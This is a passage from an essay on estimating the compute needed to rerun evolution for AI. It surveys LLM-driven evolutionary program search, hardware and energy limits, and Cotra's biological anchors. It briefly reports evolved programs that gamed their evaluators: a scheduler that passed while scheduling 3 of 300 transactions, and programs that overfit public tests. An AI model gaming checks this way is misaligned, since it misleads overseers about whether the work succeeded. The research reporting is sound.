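Random search was slower than interaction when all bytes were equally likely, but up to 53 times as fast when people chose the byte frequencies well. (Knierim and colleagues put the largest advantage at about 25, which matches their count of interactions rather than programs.) The value 64 helps because it lets a program line up its own first byte with the first byte of its neighbour, so whoever added it already understood how a replicator works. With the same search method, the choice of bytes changed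 the computation random search needed by a factor of about 300. The choice made a similar difference when the computer mutated a small share of the bytes at each step instead of writing whole programs at random.

The two papers are compatible, since the first shows that replicators can arise without random mutation and the second that they can also arise without interaction. Knierim and colleagues find that interaction is necessary for replicators to spread, because a program that never meets another can't overwrite it. When they prevented programs from combining copied pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. The first replicators therefore didn't depend on the gradual assembly of parts that made EQU possible in Avida.

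The programming language also affects whether replicators appear. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a variant of the language. No replicator appeared in SUBLEQ or the variant after billions of program runs, although hand-written ones often took over when the researchers added them.

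More computation thus made a first replicator more likely in some languages, but made no visible difference in others. It also did little to make existing replicators more capable. The 64-byte programs had almost no room to grow, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a single 65,536-byte tape without fixed boundaries between programs. Effective replicators appeared after about 180 billion instructions, or one minute of computing. They kept changing, but most stayed broadly similar, and some very short ones hardly changed. The only ability that helped a program there was copying itself.

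## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

A random change breaks most programs, which is one reason classical genetic programming has produced only short ones. Since 2023 several groups have had a large language model write the changes instead. Such a model is a neural network trained by gradient descent to continue human text, including a lot of code. The rest of the evolutionary loop stays much the same.

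This work grew quickly with FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its use on open problems in mathematics. The user first writes a simple starting program and an evaluator that runs each candidate program and scores the result. The search then repeats four steps.

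1. The computer draws two programs from a store of scored programs, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt as version 0 (the worse one) and version 1 (the better one), and adds the first line of version 2.
3. The language model writes the rest of version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. The computer discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise stores it with its score.

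The store is split into several populations, called islands. Every four hours the computer empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island, which slows premature convergence.

One of the problems was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. The points lie on a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines wrap around the edges, so in eight dimensions there are 3^8 = 6,561 points. People wrote the outer program, which adds points one at a time, always choosing the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities, and found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. The results in the paper took about a million samples from the language model. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large, so by the formula C ÷ p a success took 35 runs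 on average.

People also contributed during the search. On a related problem, the rate at which the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions, FunSearch raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the evolved program, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and limited the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the bound to 2.2202, so most of the improvement came after people had narrowed the search.

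### Why fewer mutations break the program

In classical genetic programming, people must design mutation operations by hand for each kind of problem. A language model has already learned common patterns from human code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that their model used much information about the mathematics. They see it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

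Using a language model to write mutations helps most when several changes have to match. Random mutation almost never makes the same change in five places at once, but a language model can do it in a single edit because it learned from code whose parts fit together.

Language models still write many faulty programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) describe a task on which 38% of 8,000 programs returned an error instead of a score. An evolutionary search can tolerate this because the evaluator removes the failures and more than half of the programs remain.

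There is some direct evidence that the language model matters. According to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), Romera-Paredes and colleagues couldn't find the admissible sets that gave them their growth-rate result when they used genetic algorithms with random mutations. They also couldn't find them with a different language model, although they describe their results as not very sensitive to the choice of model.

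The other advantage is that a short program can describe a large object. The largest admissible set that Romera-Paredes and colleagues found has 237,984 members, but a program of only a few lines generates it. A search over short programs therefore skips most of the unstructured possibilities. Genetic programming shares this advantage in principle, but they argue that it lacks a language model's tendency to write the kind of orderly code that people write.

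### Larger programs

FunSearch evolved one function of up to 20 lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can change whole files with hundreds of lines. It combined two Gemini models, a fast one that proposed many edits and a stronger one that occasionally proposed better ones. The prompts can include earlier programs with their scores, the output of past tests and relevant papers. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples rather than millions, so evaluating each candidate can take up to about 100 hours of computing. It runs easy tests first, and only promising programs go on to the harder ones.

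AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method that uses complex numbers to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works on blocks of a larger matrix, and its advantage over Strassen's grows with each level of blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows, which have five levels, it takes about 10% fewer multiplications.

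AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. People supplied the starting program, which already used gradient descent. The improved version took 15 mutations. One addition, a setting called weight decay, appears in two distant parts of the program: the code that uses it and the list of settings to try. An edit that changed only the first part would have referred to a setting that didn't exist.

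Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small, such as raising the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. At Google, an evolved scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and a faster multiplication routine cut the time needed to train Gemini by 1%. Google has since made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers, according to Laurynas Tamulevičius, one of its engineers.

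Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and published the failures as well as the successes. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. The researchers usually had it evolve search programs, each of which had a fixed time to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to the language model could then start a search through millions of candidates with little computation.

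They also compared two language models, one 15 to 30 times as expensive as the other. On an easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and beating the published record cost only a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate solutions.

Expert advice made a large difference. In one test, AlphaEvolve looked for small sets with a certain geometric property on a grid of q × q points. Without hints, it could leave out only on the order of q log q points. After Georgiev and colleagues told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, though not how, it eventually did. For q = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^1.5 is about 1,030,000. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem took a few hours at most on average, but this doesn't include the time needed to learn to use the system well. *Intentmaking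 and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

ShinkaEvolve, which Robert Lange, Yuki Imajuku and Edoardo Cetin released in 2025, tries to do more with less computation. It rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones and learns which of several language models to use. In its published circle-packing run, it searched for a way to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, put the cost of this 150-generation run at about $12. However, ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt stated the best known result and suggested where to put the larger circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with minimal advice.

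The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, evolves coding agents, which are programs that give a language model tools for editing and testing code. Each new agent is made when an existing one edits its own code, and the system adds it to an archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a collection of software repairs, up from 20% at the start. Later audits found flaws in the benchmark's tests, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The language model's weights never changed, so the agents improved only in how they used the model.

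By 2026 several groups had built open versions of AlphaEvolve. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine with the same budget. But language models have also helped solve open problems without evolutionary search. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) gives the example of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who used Claude Opus 4.6 to settle a long-standing question about paths through a graph.

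### What does the evolutionary part contribute?

Novikov and colleagues tested this by removing the store, so that the language model always received the same starting program. The results were much worse on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem. But this may be a weak baseline, because every attempt had to start from a crude first program.

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. Independent sampling asks the language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. The table shows results for five of the problems. It includes AlphaEvolve's published results only for reference, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert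 help.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
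| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Independent sampling equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling has inheritance but almost no selection, because any program that runs can become a parent. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from building on earlier programs and less from choosing the best ones. The evidence is limited because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. None of the $20 searches came near AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres, so the simple methods don't explain every success.

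How people framed a problem mattered more than which search method they used. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three cheaper methods lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, those three methods all reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the search had.

Oved and colleagues compared the methods' computation more carefully by counting tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Researchers usually give each method the same number of candidate programs, but an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs and grows during the run. An evolved candidate took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. With 30 million tokens, a model could generate about 1,100 evolved candidates at 27,000 tokens each, or 6,000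 independent samples at 5,000 each.

They analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. The next table gives the best evolved score divided by the best score from independent sampling, so 1.05 means a 5% advantage for evolution. Each range covers the three systems.

| Task | Equal numbers of candidates | Equal numbers of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
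| Planning data transfers | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling language model requests | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Oved and colleagues say that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of how researchers count. Their figures only partly support this, because counting tokens reduced the average advantage from 9% to 7%. The advantage was already small on four of the five tasks. Checking the winning programs made a much bigger difference. One evolved scheduler that the evaluator accepted had appeared to be five times as good as the best sampled one, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. With such programs removed, the advantage on that task fell to between 2% and 4%.

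The comparison also stops while the evolutionary runs are still improving and independent sampling has nearly levelled off, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution. Oved and colleagues think the triangle problem suits evolution because many small edits can keep improving a good solution. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt is almost as good as editing an earlier one.

More elaborate rules for choosing parents seem to add little on easy problems. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), a greedy search on circle packing scored 0.9985 after 512 model calls and ShinkaEvolve scored 0.9986.

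Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied the edits in 121 runs of four systems. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. In a typical mathematical run of 100 rounds, the best program was only six steps from the starting one. On programming contests, two of the four systems often chose programs that did better on the public tests but worse on hidden ones.

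These findings suggest that the searches refine what the language model can already write and seldom accumulate long series of changes like those that produced complex organs in nature.

### What this implies for the evolutionary argument

Researchers disagree about how much credit the search deserves. Gideoni and colleagues give most of the credit to the problem's framing, the knowledge in the prompts and the design of the tests, all of which people supply. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think that the language model suggests only marginal improvements, and that selection turns them into discoveries. Georgiev and colleagues credit the combination of human expertise and computing power. They found that AlphaEvolve works best when a solution is already within reach of current mathematics, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

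Even if selection accounts for much of these systems' success, they don't show that a blind search for intelligence would take a feasible amount of computation. The language model learned from text that people wrote, so the search starts with knowledge produced by minds that had already evolved. A rerun of evolution from the first nervous systems would start without any comparable knowledge.

By a rough calculation, the search takes far less computation than training the model. Oved and colleagues used 194 million tokens on average for 8,000 evolved candidates. If the model applies 10^11 weights to each token, at 2 FLOP per weight, the search takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Training a leading language model takes more than 10^25 FLOP, so the search adds less than about four parts in a million, although one trained model can be used for many searches.

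A language model also reduces the number of candidates more than it reduces the total computation. Each of these candidates took 5 × 10^15 FLOP, about a billion times as much as a candidate in the AutoML-Zero experiments, which evolved learning programs by random mutation.

The results may still show that prior knowledge can save a great deal of search. Georgiev and colleagues estimate that a search over programs often examines thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than an ordinary search that changes the solution directly. But we can't calculate how much search the language model's knowledge saved FunSearch, because the random-mutation searches never found the same sets. The saving could also be much smaller for a task that human code doesn't cover, such as building a mind.

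A language model that reads a program's test results and proposes a repair resembles the intelligent experimenter who Turing expected would work faster than natural selection. The model's successes therefore support the argument from evolutionary algorithms less than the argument from problem difficulty, in which engineers may use any method.

The method also needs an automatic evaluator. FunSearch works best when the evaluator is fast and gives partial credit, and when people can isolate the part of the program that needs to evolve. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, which rules out much of biology and chemistry. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues also considered theorem proving unsuitable, because a proof either works or doesn't. This limit may be weakening, since Gideoni and colleagues cite 2026 research in which both AlphaEvolve and a very simple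 evolutionary system found proofs of open theorems.

Tests of general ability are harder to automate. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design systems that answer math contest questions by calling a language model. The selected systems had mostly been lucky on a small test, and their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on new questions. They also did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

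Larger tests would reduce the luck but take more computation. At 10^14 FLOP/s, AlphaEvolve's 100 hours per candidate come to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Running a human-sized brain for one year at 10^15 FLOP/s takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly a thousand times as much. Better mutations can reduce the number of candidates that need such a test, but not the computation each test requires.

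## Could anyone run the search, and how much could good design save?

The training of the largest AI models shows how much computation a well-funded project can afford. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts the training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That was the largest known total in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, seems to have come very close, with nearly 10^27 additions and multiplications in training according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026).

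OpenAI doesn't publish the total, but we can check it against the hardware. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), the training used 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates Nvidia's H100 at about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. If each processor was only as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its rated speed, the total would be 6 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips are faster, so 10^27 is plausible.

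Cotra's estimate for all animal brains, 10^41 FLOP, is 10^14 times the computation used in the largest training run. Epoch AI reports that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. At that rate, the largest training run would reach 10^41 FLOP in 20 years. It would take 23 years if growth were fourfold a year and 18 if it were sixfold.

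Shulman and Bostrom expected much slower progress. They observed that ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, a 10^14-fold increase would take 94 years. Training compute has grown faster because companies have also bought more chips and run them for longer. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI's finding that, since 2018, companies training leading models have each year used 1.7 times as many chips, run them 1.5 times as long, and got chips 1.4 times as fast.

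These trends can't all continue for 20 years. If they did, a run like Astra's would use four billion chips for more than 900 years. It would still provide only about a thousandth of 10^41 FLOP, because the three trends together multiply training compute by only 3.6 a year. Epoch AI says growth could slow after 2027 if companies stop making their training runs longer, though they could compensate by using more chips.

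Training runs have also grown faster than the supply of chips. The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. By January 2026 it equalled more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Running at full speed, these chips could do about 10^30 FLOP a year, so 10^41 FLOP would take them 10^11 years, about seven times the age of the universe.

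No one could afford the search either. Infobae estimates that Astra's training run cost $500 million to $1 billion to operate. Heffernan reports that the computation a dollar buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Even after 20 more years of growth at that rate, 10^41 FLOP would cost more than 10^19 dollars, which is over 100,000 years of world economic output at 10^14 dollars a year.

### How much energy would it take?

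We estimate that current chips perform roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, which comes to 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at full speed. The 15 million H100s' worth of chips in The Decoder's report need a little over 10 gigawatts, which gives nearly 3 × 10^12. We round down because chips in real training runs are idle part of the time.

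At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP takes 10^29 joules. The world generated about 10^20 joules of electricity in 2022, according to a comment by Vasco Grilo on Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), an essay about what people could build with a trillion times as much computing power. A year's electricity would power about 10^32 FLOP on today's chips, so the search would need a billion years' worth. Even with all the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, the search would take 25,000 years.

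More efficient chips will help, but slowly. According to the study that Heffernan cites, efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.34 a year, which compounds to a factor of 350 over 20 years. Even after that improvement, the search would need three million years of electricity at the 2022 rate, so the 20-year extrapolation fails long before it reaches 10^41 FLOP.

Heffernan writes that the power used for training is doubling every year. By the rack figures Infobae uses, 100,000 current processors draw about 0.3 gigawatts, including cooling. If that doubled annually, in a little over 13 years a single training run would use electricity as fast as the whole world generated it in 2022. If that run lasted a year on chips 50 times as efficient as today's, it would do about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, still more than seven orders of magnitude short.

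Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit, leaves a lot of room for improvement. At roughly 10^-19 joules for each FLOP, 10^41 FLOP would take 10^22 joules, or about a century of the world's electricity. Chips would have to become ten million times as efficient to reach that level, which would take 55 years at the current rate, and engineers may never get close to the limit. The estimate is also based on a FLOP erasing only about 30 bits. With a million erasures for each FLOP, the allowance in Grilo's comment, the search would take about three million years of the world's electricity.

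### How fast would each life have to run?

Buying more machines doesn't remove the other limit, which is time, because each generation can't begin until the one before has been scored. Cotra's period of 10^16 seconds contains about 300 million generations if they last a year on average. To finish in ten years, the computer would have to run each generation in about one second. With her worms and a generation of twelve days, it would have about 0.03 seconds.

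In both cases the simulation must run about 30 million times as fast as real time. If the computer updates each brain once per simulated millisecond, it has 3 × 10^-11 seconds for each update. Light travels less than a centimetre in that time, and a processor running at two billion cycles a second takes about 16 times as long to complete a single cycle. Ten updates per simulated second instead of a thousand would allow about six cycles for each update, which is still too few for any but the simplest brains.

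If an update took a microsecond, which would be fast for a network spread over several chips, the simulation would run a thousand times as fast as real time. The whole history would then take about 300,000 years, no matter how many processors shared the work. Evolution with physical robots would be slower still, because they would live in real time. Shulman and Bostrom reckon that robots of visible size might take millions of years to repeat the important developments.

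A feasible search therefore needs far fewer generations than nature had, or much shorter lives. Stronger selection would help a little. If natural selection averaged one bit per generation, a search that averaged 5 bits, like the Atari one, might need a fifth as many generations. The rest of the reduction would have to come from better tests, better mutations or a more advanced starting point.

### What could engineers leave out?

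Shulman and Bostrom, Cotra and Kokotajlo all list ways in which an engineer could do better than natural selection.

| What happened in nature | What an engineer could do instead | Who suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Much selection acted on immunity and other traits unrelated to intelligence | Score candidates only on mental abilities | Shulman and Bostrom, Kokotajlo |
| Large brains used scarce food and took longer to mature | Make large brains free | Shulman and Bostrom, Kokotajlo |
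| Luck often decided which animals survived | Use cleaner tests | Cotra |
| Food and space set the size of populations | Choose the smallest population that works | Cotra |
| Species got stuck with designs that no small change could improve | Notice this, and raise the mutation rate or change the environment | Shulman and Bostrom, Kokotajlo |
| Nobody arranged the challenges in order of difficulty | Set a graded series of intelligence tests | Shulman and Bostrom |
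| The same lethal mutations kept occurring | Stop making them | Shulman and Bostrom |
| Tiny brains did most of the computation | Start with small brains, but spend little of the budget on them | Kokotajlo |

The savings differ greatly in size. Avoiding lethal mutations would probably save close to nothing, because an embryo that dies before its brain works adds almost nothing to a count of brain activity. Shulman and Bostrom mention a related saving that looks more promising. Similar mutations tend to have similar effects, and natural selection makes no use of this. A program could learn from earlier mutations which kinds are worth trying, and language models that write mutations already do something similar for code.

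Shrinking the population would probably save the most computation. Suppose a useful mutation occurs once in a billion births. A population of 10^21 worms then produces it a trillion times per generation, although selection needs only one copy that spreads. A population of a billion would produce it about once per generation, with a trillionth of the computation. A smaller population wouldn't save any more on this mutation. A million worms would need about a thousand generations to produce it, so the number of births would be the same and the search would take much longer.

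Large populations also average out luck. If an animal with a better brain has a 50.5% chance of surviving to breed and its rivals have a 50% chance, it takes on the order of 10,000 animals of each kind to detect the difference. The number of trials needed is proportional to the square of the noise, so a test with a tenth of the noise needs a hundredth of the trials. But the engineer can't treat the savings from small populations and cleaner tests as independent, because a small population may work only when the tests are clean.

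The savings from graded tests are harder to quantify. In Avida, the hardest logic function evolved only when simpler ones also earned rewards, so the right intermediate tests can determine whether a search succeeds. But nobody has a list of the steps between a worm's abilities and a person's.

Selecting only for intelligence might save a great deal of computation or very little. If 1% of natural selection in our lineage acted on mental abilities, a search that selected only for them could in principle progress a hundred times as fast. We don't know the real share. It also isn't clear which selection counts as wasted, since competition between predators and prey selects for speed and eyesight as well as for brains that can use them.

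Savings of this kind reduce how many candidates the computer must score, but candidates must eventually be large enough for human-level intelligence. At 3 × 10^22 FLOP for a simulated year of a human-sized brain, a training run the size of Astra's would cover only about 30,000 year-long tests, compared with the 153,600 evaluations in the Atari search. Reducing the computation much further would require designs more efficient than a brain, or tests much shorter than a year.

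Shulman and Bostrom think these improvements together would plausibly save many orders of magnitude, but they say that for all we know the number could be "5 or 10 or 25". Those savings would reduce Cotra's total to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The last figure can't be right, since a human-sized brain would use 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds. Savings of 25 orders of magnitude make sense only for the highest estimates, such as the 4 × 10^51 FLOP implied by Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neuron model. They conclude that the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends crucially on these savings, and that it might require savings of as many as 30 orders of magnitude.

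### The Crystal Nights scenario

Kokotajlo's essay contains the most concrete proposal for rerunning evolution with less computation. In his thought experiment, all computers, along with their memory and communications, suddenly become a trillion times as fast in 2016. Projects that would have used 10^23 FLOP, such as training GPT-3, can use 10^35. He describes five things that researchers could build with that much computation using the ideas of 2020. One of them reruns evolution, and he calls it Crystal Nights after a short story by Greg Egan.

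The researchers make a virtual world the size of a planet, with better physics and graphics than any video game. They fill it with primitive creatures that have many kinds of bodies and minds. Each creature's genome is made of code modules, which it can exchange with others through sexual reproduction. The world then runs for up to a billion simulated years.

Kokotajlo takes Cotra's 10^41 FLOP as the computation needed to do this without shortcuts, so his researchers have to be a million times as efficient as evolution. He suggests several ways they could reach that efficiency.

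- They could begin with large-brained land animals that already reproduce sexually. He thinks this would plausibly save at least one or two orders of magnitude.
- They could give the creatures abilities that no animal has, such as coming back to life several times or passing parts of a trained brain to their young. No skull or birth canal would limit the size of a brain.
- They could stop contests that waste effort, such as the one for larger antlers, and shake up species that have stopped improving. Nature had to wait for something like a change of climate.
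- They could fill the world with monoliths that give out food when a creature solves a reasoning puzzle. Some of these might even teach English.

He compares the last idea to dog breeding, which changed wolves much faster than natural selection did. The comparison supports the general point that deliberate selection is fast, but breeders mostly rearranged and exaggerated variation that wolves already had, so they didn't have to wait for new kinds of brain to evolve.

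Kokotajlo puts a number only on the first saving. If it is worth two orders of magnitude, the others must together supply a factor of 10,000. That doesn't seem excessive compared with the possible saving from smaller populations, which he doesn't list. But the first saving requires the brain of a large land animal, which nobody knows how to write, so the researchers would have to get it another way, perhaps by training a network with gradient descent.

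He gives a 90% chance that this amount of computation would lead to AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution within five years. That estimate covers all five projects, and most of the others rely on larger versions of existing neural networks, so we can infer little from it about his confidence in Crystal Nights alone. He also says the scenario could fail if intelligence depends on some special structure that only an even larger blind search could find.

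A commenter with experience in aerospace doubted that simulated worlds would be good enough, because engineers often lack the measurements to simulate even familiar things, such as how fuel sloshes in a tank without gravity. Kokotajlo replied that the physics doesn't have to be accurate, only complex in the right ways. In Egan's story, the creators choose physics that is easier to compute and more likely to produce intelligence. The commenter accepted this, noting that people play video games well even when the physics is unlike our own.

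Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, objected to another of the five projects, which would simulate roughly human-like brains and adjust them over 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each. He pointed out that a similar search with worms would cost about $3 at the prices of the time. It would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP to simulate each worm's 302 neurons in detail for a day, over 100 generations of 100 worms. As far as he knew, nobody had produced a convincing worm this way. He suspected that such a project leaves too many things unspecified, such as how neurons connect to each other and to the senses, and that searching over all of them would quickly exhaust the budget.

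Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron than people, because a worm's genes can specify each neuron separately. He guessed the difference was at most about a thousandfold, which would raise the price from $3 to $3,000. Shah's objection also applies to Crystal Nights, since its designers would have to decide what a genome can describe. The objection suggests designing the search could be a greater obstacle than the computation.

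Another reader argued that when we ask how much computation a technology needs, we should also ask what else that computation could do. In his own essay, Kokotajlo says that with the same 10^35 FLOP he would train a very large language model, build 50,000 agents from it, and let them compete and reproduce for 50,000 generations. That is also an evolutionary search, but it starts from a model that has already learned from most of what people have recorded. Someone with enough computation for Crystal Nights would therefore have little reason to start with primitive animals.

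There is also a moral objection to the search. One commenter thought the characters in Egan's story had little idea how much suffering they caused. The same could be true of people running a real search, which would discard enormous numbers of creatures, the later ones with minds as complex as those of intelligent animals.

The fairy-tale budget is also still far beyond what anyone can run. It is 10^8 times the computation used for Astra, and on today's chips it would take as much electricity as the world uses in a thousand years.

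### How large would the savings have to be?

The next table compares the estimates with two budgets. The first is 10^27 FLOP, about the size of Astra's training run. The second is 10^32 FLOP, what today's chips could do with a year of the world's electricity. The last two columns give the savings needed, in orders of magnitude.

| What the estimate covers | Total FLOP | Savings needed to fit 10^27 | Savings needed to fit 10^32 |
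|---|---|---|---|
| The human lineage alone, with invented averages | 10^35 | 8 | 3 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's lowest figure, as published | 3 × 10^38 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Earth's energy supply, at the human body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| All animal brains (Cotra) | 10^41 | 14 | 9 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's inputs with simple neurons | 3 × 10^44 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Earth's energy supply (Erdil) | 10^45 | 18 | 13 |
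| All animal brains, with the largest correction for luck that Ahuja and Schmidt list | 10^47 | 20 | 15 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's inputs with the most detailed neurons | 4 × 10^51 | 24.6 | 19.6 |
| Every atom, at one FLOP per second | 10^60 | 33 | 28 |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that good design could save five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving five would still leave every one of these searches larger than a current training run. Ten would be enough only for the human lineage, and 25 would be enough for everything except the atoms. Their estimates therefore cover nearly every possible answer, from hopeless to feasible today.

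People who call the route only theoretically feasible are right, on physical grounds, about anything like a full rerun. No plausible growth in chips or power stations would supply 10^29 joules, and no number of machines would get through 300 million generations of natural length in a decade. A practical search would therefore depend on savings that nobody has demonstrated. The evolutionary searches that have worked, on circuits, small programs and game-playing networks, used at most a few trillion candidates and produced nothing close to an animal's range of abilities. If intelligence evolved on Earth only through luck, the savings would have to be larger still, and the increase could be more than the six orders of magnitude in the table's correction.

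The opposing case starts from the fact that a search doesn't need to rerun all of evolution. It could cover only the last stretch, from an ape's brain to a human one. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 240,000 generations ago, at 25 years per generation. If each generation had 10,000 candidates, and each candidate were simulated for one year of its life at 10^15 FLOP per simulated second, the search would take about 7 × 10^31 FLOP. A year of the world's electricity could power more computation than that, even without better chips. To finish in ten years, the computer would have to complete each generation in 22 minutes, which means running 24,000 times as fast as real time. This is very demanding, but it doesn't require updating a simulated brain in less than one processor cycle.

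The example assumes that engineers have a brain like an ape's, that a small population is enough, and that a year-long test can reveal small differences in intelligence. If all of this held, a few more orders of magnitude in savings or growth would bring the search within the size of a large training run. The disagreement is therefore more about how far knowledge of brains, learning and testing can shorten the search than about the 10^41 FLOP that animal brains used. Engineers with more of that knowledge would also have less need for evolution to find the design.

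## What do the evolution estimates say about when human-level AI arrives?

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP became widely known through her forecast of when a project could afford to train transformative AI, which does not involve rerunning evolution. Transformative AI is her term for AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, and many readers treat it as roughly equivalent to human-level AI. She made six guesses at the computation needed to train it with the methods of 2020, each based on a different biological quantity, and combined them into a single weighted distribution. She then estimated when a project could afford that much computation.

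The table lists these guesses, which she called anchors. Its central estimates come from Epoch AI's summary of her report, and its weights come from *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander. Three anchors differ only in their horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network helped.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
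|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of up to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
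| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
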